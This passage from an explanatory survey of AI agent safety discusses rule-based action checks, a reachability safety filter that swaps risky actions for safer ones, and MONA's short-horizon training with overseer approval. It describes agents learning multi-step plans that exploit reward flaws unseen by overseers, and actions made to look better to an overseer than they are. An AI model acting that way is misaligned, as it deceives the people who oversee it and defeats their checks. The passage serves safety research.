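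Shen and colleagues do something similar with written rules. Their system stores each constraint separately, adds it to the conversation when a related task comes up, and checks proposed actions with a fixed program. GPT-5.5 then had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and its safe completions after long conversations rose from 76% to 94%. Even if all 515 runs were independent, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% per task. The check also relies on a language model to extract the rules correctly and recognise when they apply.

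### Reachability for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies safety-critical control theory to language-model agents more directly. Most safety filters for such agents block proposed outputs that they classify as unacceptable. But refusing to act isn't always safe, since a driving agent that stops responding at full speed may crash.

Their filter instead tries to predict where the agent's actions will lead and replaces a risky action with a safer one. It works with the model's latent representation, the internal numbers that encode the situation, so nobody has to describe every relevant fact by hand. They train the filter with reinforcement learning for safety, and it can be used with different models. In simulated driving and online-shopping tasks, it kept agents from crashing or going bankrupt without reducing their performance.

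Failure is easy to define in both tests. A filter for general office work would first need someone to label which situations count as failures, and any mistakes in the labels would carry over to the filter. Because the filter learns from an internal representation, it can also fail to distinguish a situation that leads to failure from one that doesn't. The results therefore support this approach more for narrow tasks than for an agent with access to a whole company's systems.

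### The case for short horizons

A long training horizon can create a risk of its own, because it rewards an agent for plans that pay off only after many steps. If people don't understand the early steps, they may not notice that the plan exploits a flaw in the reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes training that removes the motive for such plans. The agent optimises only the present step, as if γ were 0, and its reward has two parts:

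reward now + an overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer may look far ahead, and their approval reflects how much they expect the action to help later. An agent trained this way can still do useful long-term work, but it gains nothing from a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand.

This can also prevent accidents in the corridor. Suppose the agent gets 2 points for entering cell 7 and nothing for staying in cell 6. With γ = 0 and no approval term, it walks through the one-way door. If the overseer knows about the pit and gives the step an approval of −3, the agent stays, however long the slope is. This is the same remedy as penalising the first doomed state, and it fails in the same way if the overseer doesn't know about the pit.

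Another drawback of *MONA* is that an agent can still exploit errors in the reward for a single step, for example by taking an action that looks better to the overseer than it is. The paper argues that this kind of cheating is easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps. That seems plausible when an expert can judge each action, but less so when even experts cannot foresee the consequences.

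A short horizon helps keep an agent from learning harmful plans that bring reward later, but it does not help against late accidents that neither the agent nor the overseer foresees. An agent that runs for days has more time to cause such accidents. Whether a short horizon makes an agent safer depends on which danger is greater. *ProCredit* reports higher scores without a discount, which suggests that developers also have a reason to prefer long horizons. But they could use different horizons for rewards and safety checks, for example by rewarding an agent one step at a time and testing it on runs of 10,000 actions.
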